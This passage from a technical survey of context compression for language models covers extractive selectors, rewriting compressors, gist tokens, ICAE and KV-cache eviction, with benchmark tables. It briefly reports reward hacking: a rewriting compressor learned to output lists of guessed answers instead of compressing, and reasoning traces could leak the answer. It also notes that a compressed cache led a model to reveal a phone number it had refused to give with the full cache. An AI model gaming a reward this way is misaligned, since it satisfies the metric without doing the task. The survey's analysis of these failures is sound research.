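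The four datasets also pose similar tasks. All of them consist of questions with short factual answers, the documents come from the same copy of Wikipedia, and the reader is instructed to answer in one to five words. A sentence containing a name or date that matches the question is a good choice for all four. The selector also receives each new question before it chooses sentences, so the experiment never reuses an extract made for an earlier question.

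The documents in LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, differ more from the training documents. With the compression ratio held near 5×, the selector scored a token F1 of 48.3 on long articles from several fields, against 40.6 for the full text. It almost matched the full text on research papers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and scripts, it scored 18.6 against 23.6 for the full text. LLMLingua-2, which never sees the question, scored 20.8 there with slightly shorter contexts. The selector may do worse on stories because the evidence for an answer can be spread over scenes that share few words with the question, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

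An appendix tests the HotpotQA selector on a task other than question answering. The selector compresses government reports, groups of news stories and meeting transcripts, and a reader model summarizes the compressed text. At about 5× compression, the ROUGE-L scores were 17.4, 16.9 and 18.1, between 1.1 and 1.4 points lower than with the full documents. LLMLingua-2 scored slightly lower on all three. LongLLMLingua came within 0.2 points of the full documents or beat them, but it kept more text, especially from the news stories, which it compressed only 3.1×.

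EffComp's advantage over other compressors mostly disappears on summarization, but its extracts remain usable. ROUGE-L may also be too coarse to show much, since even the full documents scored only 18 to 19. When the selector chose its own length, it kept about 8% of the government reports and 71% of the news stories, which suggests that it learned how much to keep from short-answer questions. The paper warns that the method may not work well for summarization. The experiment did not include the selector as it was before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the question-answering reward made the selector worse at supporting summaries.

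### Rewriters that pass on the answer

EffComp can only pass sentences from the documents to the reader model. A compressor that writes its own text can earn the reward more easily by working out the answer and writing it down. The reader model can then answer correctly, but the compressed context is of little use for anything else.

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) tries to stop the compressor from giving away the answer. The compressor is a reasoning model that sees the question and writes a reasoning trace, which a frozen reader model then uses as its compressed context. The reward depends on the higher of exact match and F1, and on staying within the budget. A rule-based check sets the reward to zero if the trace states the answer directly.

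Such a rule is hard to define, because a legitimate piece of evidence can also be the complete answer. In one of the paper's example traces, the question is when a woman named Gina launched an advertising campaign, and the trace states that the first mention is on 29 January 2023. Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 70.0 with contexts compressed 8×, against 55.6 with the full text. A gain that large probably means that the writer did part of the reader's reasoning as well as removing distractions.

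A compressor that rewrites text without being given the question can also exploit the reward. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) trained one on MeetingBank, a collection of meeting transcripts, and first rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to output many possible answers instead of compressing the text. The reader could then presumably pick the one that fitted the question.

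### Cmprsr's summary reward

Zakazov and colleagues replaced the questions with a summary. They generated it from the original transcript, then measured how probable a frozen reader found that same summary when it had only the compressed text:

quality = 1 / (1 − average log-probability per token of the summary).

An average of −1 gives a quality of 0.5, and −0.25 gives 0.8. A list of guesses helps less here because the reader has to predict a whole passage. A second reward equals 1 minus any excess over the requested length. Unlike EffComp's selector, the writer earns nothing extra for going below that length.

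The writer started as Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. It was first trained to imitate compressions by GPT-4.1 mini, then trained with GRPO on the summary reward. That reward never involved factual questions, so testing the writer on them is a change of task.

The untrained model often missed its target length, so the published scores also allow a comparison at nearly equal actual length. The table pairs settings at which each model kept about a third of the text, with the share kept in brackets. Summary scores are BERTScores, which measure similarity of meaning and vary within a narrow range.

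| Test | Qwen3-4B | After imitation | After GRPO (Cmprsr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank summaries | 0.889 (29%) | 0.894 (32%) | 0.903 (33%) |
| MeetingBank questions | 0.22 (29%) | 0.28 (32%) | 0.35 (32%) |
| LongBench summaries | 0.875 (29%) | 0.874 (29%) | 0.886 (31%) |
| LongBench questions | 0.19 (32%) | 0.21 (32%) | 0.19 (34%) |

The summary reward helped with questions about the same kind of document and with summaries of new kinds of document. The gain disappeared when both the task and the documents changed. The last row is weak evidence of a loss because Cmprsr's score on LongBench questions stays at 0.18 or 0.19 whether it keeps a tenth of the text or half, so the score hardly depends on what Cmprsr keeps.

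Cmprsr's advantage over LLMLingua-2, which was also trained on MeetingBank transcripts, depends on the task. When both were asked to keep 30% of the text, Cmprsr scored 0.35 on MeetingBank questions and LLMLingua-2 scored 0.33, but LLMLingua-2 kept only 27%. Interpolating between LLMLingua-2's results at 27% and 47% gives about 0.35 at Cmprsr's length, matching Cmprsr's score. On MeetingBank summaries, the same calculation leaves Cmprsr ahead, 0.903 to 0.894. Its largest advantage was on GSM8K, a set of short mathematics problems, where it solved 46% and LLMLingua-2 solved 13% with about a third of the text. Deleting words from a short problem tends to make it unsolvable, but rewriting can shorten it and keep the quantities.

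In a separate experiment, Zakazov and colleagues left Qwen3-4B's weights unchanged and had another model repeatedly revise its compression instructions, using the MeetingBank questions it had answered worst. The effect of these questions is visible in the wording of the instructions. The original instructions asked for a short text that kept the necessary information. The best revised version required full names and official titles, who proposed and seconded each motion, exact vote counts and funding amounts. It also required every expression of gratitude and every acknowledgment of mentoring, because some of the questions had asked about them.

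Answers about held-out meetings improved by 0.51 on a ten-point scale. The revised instructions did not visibly hurt results on LongBench questions. At the tightest setting, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 with the same amount of text. However, names and figures are common answers to those questions too, and none of the tests measured what the compressor dropped in order to keep the thank-yous.

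## Gist tokens, xRAG and the In-Context Autoencoder on tasks beyond question answering

People can't read soft tokens, so researchers infer what the tokens contain from how well a reader model performs with them, or by training another model to turn them back into text. Few of the soft-token systems below were trained on question answering alone, so they are useful for comparison and show how much detail is lost even with other training signals.

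### One gist token in place of an instruction

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, wanted to avoid having a model process the same instruction repeatedly. Their prompt contains an instruction such as "Translate this to French", then one or more gist tokens, then the input to work on. Each token can normally attend to everything before it, but they changed the attention mask, which sets which tokens can attend to which, so that nothing after the gist tokens can attend to the instruction. The input and output can still attend to the gist tokens, so whatever the model needs from the instruction has to pass through them. The compressed context consists of the keys and values computed at the gist token positions, which a developer can store and use with many inputs. The same model computes these keys and values and uses them to produce the output.

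If t is the instruction, G(t) its compressed form, x the input and y the desired output, training minimizes

loss = −log p(y | G(t), x).

This is the ordinary loss for teaching a model to follow instructions. It doesn't reward the model for being able to reproduce t, so a word in the instruction matters only if it helps predict an output. The model also has to compress the instruction before seeing the input, so it resembles a question-agnostic writer.

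The training set had about 130,000 examples covering more than 100,000 different instructions. Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the gist model's outputs with those of a model trained the same way but without the altered mask. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. With one gist token, the LLaMA-7B gist model won 48.6% of comparisons on instructions from its training set, 49.7% on new instructions of the same kind and 45.8% on instructions written by people, which averaged 26 tokens. More gist tokens made little difference, and ten were sometimes worse than one.

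One of the failures came from FLAN-T5-XXL, the other model in the experiment, which was instructed to put a news headline into one of seven categories. For a headline about a Banksy exhibition, the uncompressed model answered "Arts & Culture" and the gist model answered "Culture". A person would accept that answer, but it would fail in a program that sorts articles by the exact category name. Each headline tests only one of the seven names, and a model can often get the meaning right without the exact wording. The gist model was trained on instruction following, so the case isn't evidence about question answering in particular. It illustrates that any loss on a downstream output preserves exact wording only as far as the training outputs depend on it.

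### Details that don't fit the theme

Later gist models compress long documents one segment at a time. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, compared several designs by training them further on 3 billion tokens of general text. Each model learned to predict the next token while seeing earlier segments only through their gist tokens. The best design spread the gist tokens evenly through the text and kept their keys and values. Its scores with Llama 3.1 8B varied greatly by task.

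| Task | Full text | Compressed 4× | Compressed 32× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| Summarization | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Synthetic recall tests | 93.9 | 40.6 | 11.9 |

Question answering held up well even though this training used no questions. At 4× compression, the model had lost more than half of its score on exact recall, but this loss was almost invisible in the question-answering scores. A developer who tests a compressor only with ordinary questions could easily miss a loss this large.

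Deng and colleagues also tested which details compression loses first. They inserted a sentence giving a "special food" or an eight-digit number into documents about a particular subject. Half the time the sentence named the document's own subject, and otherwise it named an unrelated "Mr. Tree".

| Planted detail | Sentence about | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | The document's subject | 89.8 | 50.7 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
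| Food | Mr. Tree | 89.6 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Number | The document's subject | 84.5 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Number | Mr. Tree | 84.4 | 59.0 | 20.9 | 16.6 |

At 4× compression, the model kept both kinds of sentence. At 8× it lost much more of the surprising one, and by 32× it had lost most of both. The text that follows a passage tends to stay on its theme, so a stray fact about Mr. Tree would rarely have helped predict it. This is a problem for reuse because a later task may need that off-theme detail. The test scores only the final answers, though, so some of the missing details may have been stored in a form that the model couldn't retrieve.

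The compressed model was also less accurate at copying long strings. On a 32-digit identifier, it was less than half as accurate on the whole string as on the first four digits, while the uncompressed model was about equally accurate at any length. Deng and colleagues call this "lost along the way". The compressed model's predictions were also worse at the start of each segment, where it has only compressed text to work from.

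A separate 8-billion-parameter decoder, trained to reconstruct the original text from the gist tokens, recovered 77.3% of the words and word pieces at 4× compression and 10.0% at 32×. Adding a reconstruction loss to the gist model's training raised its synthetic recall score at 4× from 40.6 to 62.0 without lowering its score on questions about retrieved documents. Giving more weight to words that are hard to predict without the earlier segments raised recall at 4× to 54.3. At 32×, the reconstruction loss raised recall only from 11.9 to 13.1, so a better loss can't do much when there are so few gist tokens to hold the text.

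### Five tasks for xRAG and LLMLingua

xRAG takes compression about as far as it can go and represents a whole context with one soft token. It starts from a document embedding, the vector that a search system uses to find similar documents. A small trained network converts this vector into a form the reader accepts, and both the embedding model and the reader stay frozen. The network first learns to help the reader reconstruct texts and then trains on a set of downstream tasks.

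Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, tested xRAG and the word-deleting compressor LLMLingua on five tasks, with Mistral-7B as the reader. The percentages are losses relative to the full context.

| Task | Full context | No context | xRAG | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 0.664 | 0.276 | 0.297 (−55%) | 0.306 (−54%) |
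| TriviaQA (exact match) | 0.773 | 0.590 | 0.691 (−11%) | 0.727 (−6%) |
| QuAC, questions in a conversation (BERTScore) | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.838 (−4%) | 0.846 (−3%) |
| Summaries of scientific papers (BERTScore) | 0.834 | not applicable | 0.803 (−4%) | 0.805 (−4%) |
| GSM8K mathematics (exact match) | 0.477 | 0.440 | 0.336 (−30%) | 0.305 (−36%) |

xRAG's HotpotQA result is worse than a loss of 55% suggests, because Mistral can guess 27.6% of the answers with no documents. xRAG's token therefore provided only about 5% of the benefit of having them. Irrelevant paragraphs accounted for much of LLMLingua's poor result. Given only the relevant ones, it scored 0.696, against 0.374 for xRAG and 0.772 for the uncompressed paragraphs. But LLMLingua only shortened those prompts from 341 words to 312, while xRAG cut them to 65.

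The small losses on QuAC and summarization are misleading. Removing the context entirely also lowers BERTScore on QuAC by only 4%, so the score there is weak evidence of whether the reader had the information. Łajewska and colleagues therefore had a language model split each response into claims and rate how well the source supported them. For summaries of scientific papers, the average rating was 0.97 with the full text, 0.62 with LLMLingua and 0.39 with xRAG. The summaries made from compressed text still read like summaries of scientific papers, but the papers did not support many of their claims.

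On GSM8K, the reader did worse with compressed worked examples than with none. It solved 44.0% of problems without examples, 33.6% with examples compressed by xRAG and 30.5% with examples compressed by LLMLingua. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that the reader can't interpret the compressed examples properly. By contrast, compressing a long series of examples 4× raised the score from 62.3 to 70.6 in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where the reader itself had learned to use gist tokens.

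When asked to write out what an xRAG token contained, Mistral reproduced about 28% of the names, dates and other entities in texts that were not in xRAG's pretraining data. It mostly recovered the general topic. Łajewska and colleagues then retrained xRAG, first on single sentences and then on longer texts with one token per sentence. With one token per sentence, the share of entities recovered rose from 13% to 50%. On HotpotQA with only the relevant paragraphs, this version scored 0.462, compared with 0.375 for their reproduction of the original one-token xRAG. With all the paragraphs, it scored 0.145 and the reproduction scored 0.286. The new tokens held more of the text, but the reader model couldn't pick out and combine what it needed from a long sequence of them.

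### The In-Context Autoencoder in a coding agent

The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) uses one copy of a language model as a writer, which turns a text into soft tokens called memory tokens, and a second copy as a frozen reader. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the writer. In pretraining, the reader has to reproduce the original text from the memory tokens in half of the examples and continue the text in the other half. The writer then trains on a particular task, originally question answering. It compresses the document without seeing the question, and the reader answers from the memory tokens followed by the question in ordinary text. The loss on the answer is used to update the writer.

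In *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a JetBrains Research study, Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues tried this method on code. They used Qwen3-8B for both copies and aimed for one memory token per four tokens of text. Besides SQuAD, they tested the method on RepoQA, in which the model must find a function in a code repository from a short description, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix over many steps.

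| | SQuAD, exact match | RepoQA, share correct | SWE-bench Verified, issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, full text | 0.54 | 0.65 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned model, full text | 0.70 | 0.85 | 86 |
| ICAE | 0.67 | 0.69 | 7 |

Gelvan and colleagues fine-tuned the writer separately for each task, so their results don't test whether a compressor trained on SQuAD answers can be reused to compress code. The untuned base model is a weak baseline for the first two tasks because ICAE was trained on them. Compared with the fine-tuned model, compression lowered the score by 0.03 on SQuAD and 0.16 on RepoQA. The gap of 79 issues on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because fine-tuning could update all of the model's weights for that task.

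ICAE shortened contexts by only 2.0 times overall on SWE-bench, compared with 3.74 times on RepoQA, because it left short observations and the agent's own actions as ordinary text. Tighter compression therefore can't explain its failure on SWE-bench. The agent using ICAE also fitted more steps into its context window, 113 on average compared with 81 for the base model.

Gelvan and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the fine-tuning looked only one step ahead. The agent alternates between an action, such as opening a file, and an observation of the result. At step k the model learned to predict the next action from the history, with loss

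−log p(action k | earlier history, compressed observation k−1).

The earlier history also contained compressed observations, but training updated the writer only through the latest one. Suppose the third observation contains a setting that the agent will need at step nine. The loss at step four doesn't depend on that setting, and the loss at step nine updates the writer only through its compression of observation eight. The one-step loss therefore never trains the writer to keep information for later steps. In the terms used for the contract, the training questions are all of the form "What should be done next?"

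This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the writer must drop such details. The same weights compress every observation, so the writer will keep a setting if settings of that kind often matter at the next step. It was also trained during pretraining to keep whatever was needed to reproduce the text. For the writer to drop such details, the one-step loss would have to erode that ability, or pretraining would have to leave it too weak.

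The rival explanation is that small copying errors accumulate. When Gelvan and colleagues had the model reconstruct compressed text, it sometimes altered file paths and web addresses, for instance by adding a folder name. The agent's editing tool replaces text only if the agent quotes the existing lines exactly, so one wrong character can make an edit fail. A mistake on SQuAD affects only one answer, while an error at any step of an agent's work could ruin the whole attempt. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, only 37% of 100-step attempts would avoid one. In practice, an agent can notice a failed edit and try again, so the effect depends on how often it recovers.

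Other results in the paper fit both explanations. ICAE's individual actions were slightly more similar to a successful expert's than the base model's were (0.51 against 0.48), yet it completed fewer tasks. In one hand-made demonstration, the agent read a file containing an installation command, tried a few other things, and ran the right command only after opening the file a second time. It could evidently read a detail out of memory tokens, but we can't tell from a single staged example whether it had lost the detail the first time.

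Gelvan and colleagues propose two experiments to separate the explanations and leave them to future work. Compressing only the most recent steps would keep the older observations intact, which should help if the writer drops what later steps need. Compressing a random share of the steps would show how much damage the copying errors do. They also suggest reinforcement learning over whole attempts, which would reward the writer for keeping details that matter much later.

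### New question sets and an independent decoder

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, argue that much of ICAE's weakness comes from its architecture. They found that its memory tokens tend to draw on the same parts of a text and leave other parts barely covered, because each token chooses where to look independently of the rest. Their alternative, ComprExIT, takes the internal states that a frozen language model computes for the text and shares them out among a set of slots. If Π(t, k) is the amount that text token t sends to slot k, and there are K slots, the plan must satisfy

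Σₖ Π(t, k) = ρₜ for every token t, and Σₜ Π(t, k) = 1/K for every slot k.

A token's total contribution across the slots is limited to ρₜ, so it can't fill every slot at once, and each slot must receive the same total amount. Training still sets ρₜ, so it can reduce the share of a token that never helps.

ComprExIT was trained on 1 billion tokens of general text and then on six question-answering datasets, always compressing 4× without seeing the questions. Ye and colleagues tested it on the same six datasets and on six others, whose sources included biomedical papers, textbooks, film plots and school examinations. The table gives the average F1 with Llama 3.2 3B. In the full-text comparison, the model received the whole passage and a few trained tokens.

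| | Datasets used in training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 73.4 | 67.7 |
| ComprExIT | 72.9 | 60.2 |
| ICAE | 65.9 | 51.9 |

ComprExIT scored an average of 0.5 points below the full text on the datasets it had trained on, and 7.4 points below on new ones. Narrow training is one possible reason. Another is that compression lost information on both, but gains on some familiar datasets offset the loss. Among the familiar datasets, ComprExIT fell 12.7 points behind on SQuAD and 4.4 on Natural Questions, but gained on the other four. A compressor can't add information to a passage, so the gains probably come from adapting to those datasets, which ComprExIT had more trainable weights to do. That advantage would shrink on new datasets, so the average would show more of the loss.

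The paper also reports good results on other tasks, but these don't test reuse after question-answering training either. For summaries of news articles, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned every method on the summarization dataset, and ComprExIT scored a ROUGE-L of 0.262 against 0.253 with the full text. For fact-checking and for classifying film reviews from examples, they used models trained only on general text, before any question-answering training. ComprExIT scored 64.4 on fact-checking, against 62.0 for the full-text model, and 69.2 on film reviews, against 72.3.

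A high score could simply mean that a compressor has learned to suit its own reader. In their most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues therefore froze the compressors after question-answering training and trained a small new decoder from scratch to recover the passages from the compressed contexts. The decoder's average loss per token was 0.64 for ComprExIT and 4.29 for ICAE, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 53% with ComprExIT and 1.4% with ICAE.

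Training on answers therefore doesn't have to erase the rest of a passage. Most of the text remained recoverable with one slot for every four tokens and an architecture that spreads its attention. The decoder was tested only on new passages from the six familiar datasets, so this test can't explain the drop on the other six. The retrained xRAG also showed that text a specially trained decoder can recover isn't necessarily usable by the reader.

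In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) more directly test reusing a writer trained on questions. Their writer has only 13 million trainable parameters when paired with Qwen2.5-7B, which stays frozen as the reader. They trained one version on questions about chat histories and another on questions about documents like those in the test, then compared the two on LongBench's document questions. The reader scored 43.8 when given the full text.

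| Writer trained on questions about | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat histories | 45.1 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Documents of the test's kind | 49.1 | 43.8 | 37.8 |

Training on the wrong kind of source lowered scores by 3 to 5 points at the same compression. Soft tokens can also influence how a reader phrases its answer, so the gap doesn't measure missing facts alone. Xu and colleagues found that formatting problems accounted for part of the decline with another reader, Qwen3-8B.

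In their experiments with chat histories, the average score again understated the loss of detail. On LongMemEval, overall accuracy fell only from 0.490 with the full evidence to 0.452 with an ICAE compressing 4.1×, but accuracy on questions about specific facts the user had stated fell from 0.946 to 0.548. LatentPress scored 0.938 on those questions at a similar compression because a hand-written rule leaves the user's messages uncompressed and shortens only the assistant's.

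### Latent Context Language Models

Li and colleagues tried to solve the problem with much broader training. They trained each of their soft-token systems, called Latent Context Language Models, on nearly 400 billion tokens, including web pages, code, step-by-step reasoning, long documents, conversations and instructions. Compressed and ordinary passages alternated within a document, so the reader learned to use soft tokens anywhere in its context.

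Early experiments showed why training needed to mix reconstruction with text prediction. A model trained only to reconstruct its input did so almost perfectly but couldn't perform any other task. One trained only to predict the following text could reason from a compressed context but was unreliable on exact strings. In the final mixture, reconstruction made up about a sixth of the continued pretraining tokens.

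| Test | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| LongBench, English and code tasks | 45.3 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| LongHealth, questions on patient records | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K, with the whole problem compressed | 93.3 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 81.3 |

At 4× compression, scores fell by at most about 4 points on tests that range from clinical records to arithmetic. This is the best evidence so far that one question-agnostic writer can serve many purposes. Not all the tests were new to it, because its fine-tuning data included HotpotQA, which is also part of LongBench. The compression budget also still mattered, since at 16× the RULER score was 17 points below the full-text score even after this training.

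Li and colleagues also had the model compress its own reasoning while it worked. On the MATH benchmark, it repeatedly replaced 512 tokens of earlier reasoning with 32 soft tokens and kept the most recent 256 tokens as text. It solved 90.5% of the problems, compared with 92.5% without compression. A model can therefore work from compressed context over many steps without failing as Gelvan and colleagues' coding agent did. However, the fine-tuning had included continuing a line of reasoning from compressed earlier parts, but not coding agents working from compressed observations. A mathematical argument may also depend less on copying long file paths exactly.

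Training this broadly takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once and can then compress any text in a single pass. Cartridges, by contrast, trains a separate compact cache for each collection of documents. Li and colleagues also gave the reader model a tool that reopens any 1,024-token segment in its original wording, to recover details that the soft tokens don't preserve. At 16× compression, this tool substantially improved the model's scores on finding facts planted in long texts.

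## Caches compressed for one question and reused for another

Most KV cache eviction methods aren't trained on answers, so they isolate the effect of selecting cache entries for one question. If one of these methods works well when it selects entries for each new question, but badly when an old selection is reused for a new question, training can't be the reason.

### How SnapKV selects entries

Each attention head in each layer of a transformer has its own keys and values in the cache. To process a new token, a head compares that token's query vector with the stored keys to get weights that add up to 1, then averages the stored values using those weights. An entry with a weight near zero hardly affects the result, so deleting it should do little harm.

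Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, use the end of the prompt to predict which entries the answer will need. Once the model has built the full cache, SnapKV takes the last few tokens, called the observation window, and adds up the attention they give to each earlier position j:

votes(j) = Σ attention from i to j, over all positions i in the window.

The question usually comes last, so many of the votes come from its tokens. Suppose two tokens of "What is the annual fee?" give attention weights of 0.30 and 0.20 to the fee figure in a contract, and 0.01 and 0.02 to the liability cap. The votes add up to 0.50 for the fee figure and 0.03 for the cap.

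Before choosing which positions to keep, SnapKV pools each position's votes with those of its neighbours. Without this step, the model might retrieve only the country code of a phone number and invent the rest. Each head then keeps its highest-scoring positions and the whole window, and SnapKV evicts everything else, so different heads can keep different parts of the text.

This works well for one question. With only 1,024 cache entries per attention head, a model found a sentence hidden in documents of up to 140,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell only slightly at lengths up to 380,000 tokens.

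Li, Huang and colleagues also gave a model different instructions about the same document and found that it relied on different cache entries. They use this to argue against fixed selection rules, since SnapKV can make a new selection for each prompt. The finding is an equally good reason not to reuse the entries SnapKV selected for one prompt with another.

### Several questions about one passage

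SQuAD has several questions for each passage, so it is a convenient test of reuse. In *KVzip*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared three procedures with Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 10% to 100% of the cache. In the first, the model reread the passage for every question, and SnapKV selected which cache entries to keep each time. In the second, SnapKV selected entries for the first question, and the model answered the others from the same cache. The third used their own method, KVzip, which compresses the passage once without seeing any question.

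Accuracy stayed high when SnapKV selected again for each question, but dropped significantly when the model reused the first question's cache. The passages, the model and the selection rule were the same, so the drop comes from using a selection made for the first question to answer a different one. The paper plots these accuracies against budget but doesn't give the values.

Kim and colleagues print one comparison for Qwen2.5-7B with 30% of the cache kept. When neither method saw a question before compressing, accuracy was 94.37% for KVzip and 32.15% for SnapKV. This differs slightly from reusing a cache compressed for an earlier question, because SnapKV selected entries using the end of the passage instead. Short passages also put SnapKV at a disadvantage. One SQuAD passage in the paper has 163 tokens, so a 30% budget is about 49 entries per head on average, and the observation window takes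 16 of them.

The attention weights show why cache entries selected for one question serve another poorly. For a passage on the University of Notre Dame, one question was to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes, and another was what stands in front of the Main Building. Entries that received strong attention for one question tended to receive little for the other.

### How KVzip scores entries by reconstruction

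KVzip replaces the question with an instruction to repeat the text. If a cache contains enough to reproduce a document, it should also contain enough to answer questions about it. The procedure uses the unmodified model and has five steps:

1. The model reads the document and builds the full cache.
2. KVzip divides the document into chunks of about 2,000 tokens.
3. For each chunk, the model receives the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the chunk's actual text. From the second chunk on, the instruction also quotes the last eight tokens of the chunk before. The model doesn't have to generate the repetition, so one pass per chunk is enough.
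4. Each cache entry gets a score equal to the highest attention weight it receives from any token in that pass.
5. KVzip keeps the highest-scoring entries across all heads, up to the budget, and evicts the others.

In symbols, the score of entry j is

S(j) = maxᵢ attention from i to j,

where i runs over the instruction and the repeated text, and over all the query heads that share the entry.

SnapKV scores a cache entry by adding up the attention it receives, but KVzip takes the maximum, so an entry that matters at only one point in the text can still score highly. The model can predict much of a text from its own knowledge and from what it has just repeated, and it attends less to the cache for those parts. KVzip should therefore favour surprising details, such as the sentences about Mr. Tree that gist tokens lost first, although the paper doesn't test that directly.

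Kim and colleagues tested the compressed caches on 12 benchmarks, covering retrieval, questions about long documents, mathematics, summarization and code. With Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 30% of the cache preserved performance on all the retrieval tasks but one. The cache could be cut to 20% to 30% for tasks that required understanding a text, and to 10% for summarization and tasks with repetitive contexts. SnapKV and two other eviction methods, which also compressed the cache without the question, did noticeably worse on retrieval even when they kept 90% of it.

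Scoring takes about twice as much computation as the first reading, which makes little sense for one question but can be worthwhile over many. Scoring also requires the whole text. When Kim and colleagues had the model repeat only the first or last tenth of the passage, SQuAD accuracy fell.

Compression can cause losses that these benchmarks would miss. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was given a text that contained a person's phone number. It refused to reveal the number when it had the full cache, but gave it when it had only 40% of the cache. A question-answering benchmark would count the lost refusal as an improvement, because the model gave the correct number.

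### An audit with and without the question

Published cache methods are hard to compare because they differ in budgets, models and access to the question. In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) varied whether the question was present during compression and held the other conditions fixed. They tested six published methods and three trivial rules on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, removing 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the cache. They ran every combination on the same 650 RULER problems and collected 144,300 answers, including those from uncompressed caches.

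The three trivial rules were deleting entries at random, keeping the keys with the smallest magnitude, and keeping the start and most recent part of the text. The table shows each method's average lead over the best of these rules, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The number in brackets is how many of 36 comparisons the method won, with one comparison for each combination of model, task group and budget.

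| Method | What determines an entry's score | Lead without the question | Lead with the question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | How far its key differs from the average key | +0.171 (31) | +0.183 (33) | +0.011 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +0.095 (21) | +0.198 (33) | +0.103 |
| AdaKV | SnapKV's votes, with a flexible budget per head | −0.018 (16) | +0.154 (28) | +0.172 |
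| ExpectedAttention | An estimate of attention from future tokens | −0.051 (14) | −0.027 (15) | +0.024 |
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 (13) | +0.132 (25) | +0.198 |

Of the five methods, TOVA ranked first and SnapKV fourth when the question was available during compression, but KeyDiff ranked first and SnapKV last when it was not. Without the question, SnapKV and AdaKV also lost on average to the best trivial rule, which they had beaten with it. That rule was usually to keep the beginning and end of the text, which requires no scoring.

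SnapKV sometimes scored poorly even when the question was visible during compression. On retrieval tasks using Qwen2.5-7B with 90% of the cache removed, SnapKV scored 0.230 with the question and 0.077 without it, while the full cache scored 0.993. KeyDiff scored 0.663 without the question.

Based on the order of six methods, Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a method depends on the question to the extent that the question contributes to its scores. The question is inside the window that SnapKV and AdaKV use to collect votes, while TOVA uses attention from one token and KeyDiff uses no attention. The order does not fit the hypothesis perfectly, since ExpectedAttention never observes the question directly yet changed slightly more than H2O, which adds up attention from the whole prompt, including the question. That difference was only 0.003, too small to be strong evidence for or against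 the hypothesis.

H2O is missing from the table because it needs a different implementation of attention. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, switching to that implementation lowered the score from 0.897 to 0.611 even without compression. Luo and colleagues therefore withdrew their conclusion about H2O's rank.

KeyDiff's first place also depends on the benchmark. RULER hides facts in repetitive filler, where an unusual key is a good sign of an important token. On the more natural documents in LongBench, again without the question, KeyDiff still beat the trivial rules with Llama and Qwen, by 0.019 to 0.088. But with Qwen and 75% of the cache removed, TOVA beat them by more than KeyDiff did (0.105 compared with 0.088). Luo and colleagues didn't run LongBench with the question in view, so the large changes for SnapKV and AdaKV were measured only on RULER.

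The audit measures the benefit of seeing the right question but doesn't test reusing a cache selected for a different question. In calculations on short strings, Nagle and colleagues also found a large benefit from using the question. A developer who reuses a cache can't get this benefit, so benchmark scores obtained when the compressor is given the question overstate how well a reused cache will work.

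### How much of the cache different queries use

In *REFINEKV*, Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) measured how much the useful parts of a cache overlap across attention queries. An attention query is the vector that a head compares with the stored keys when it processes one token, so a single user's question and its answer involve many of them. For each query, they selected the cache entries with the highest weights until these accounted for 90% of its attention.

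On average, one attention query needed 17.6% of the cache, and using only those entries changed the attention output by about 10%. Together, the entries selected for all the queries covered 96.4% of the cache. Tokens attend strongly to their immediate neighbours, which could by itself make the combined share large, so Lian and colleagues also left out the 64 tokens just before each query. The gap between the single-query and combined shares remained substantial. A whole question probably needs a share between the two, since its tokens don't all use the same entries.

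Any fixed selection of less than 96.4% of the entries therefore leaves out some that at least one query selected. A cache cut to 30% leaves out 70% of the entries, and nearly all of those were selected by some query. Lian and colleagues conclude that a fixed subset can't work for all queries.

That claim is too strong if "work" means giving correct answers, because KVzip kept most of its accuracy with 30% of the cache. An entry counts towards the 96.4% even if only one query selected it, and other entries may carry the same information. The combined share also grows quickly with more queries. If each query picked 17.6% of the entries at random, 17 queries would cover about 96%. The measurement shows that a small fixed cache can't reproduce the model's attention for every query, but it doesn't show how many answers would change.

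Their own system, RefineKV, avoids the choice by keeping every entry. It divides the cache into blocks of 32 tokens and stores an average key and value for each block. At every step, it estimates how much error each average would cause for the current query, and reads the original entries only where that error might be large. With RefineKV, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.2 on RULER tasks with 128,000 tokens, compared with 73.4 with full attention, and generated text 1.56 times as fast. The cache takes up as much memory as before.

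### Selecting for a described task

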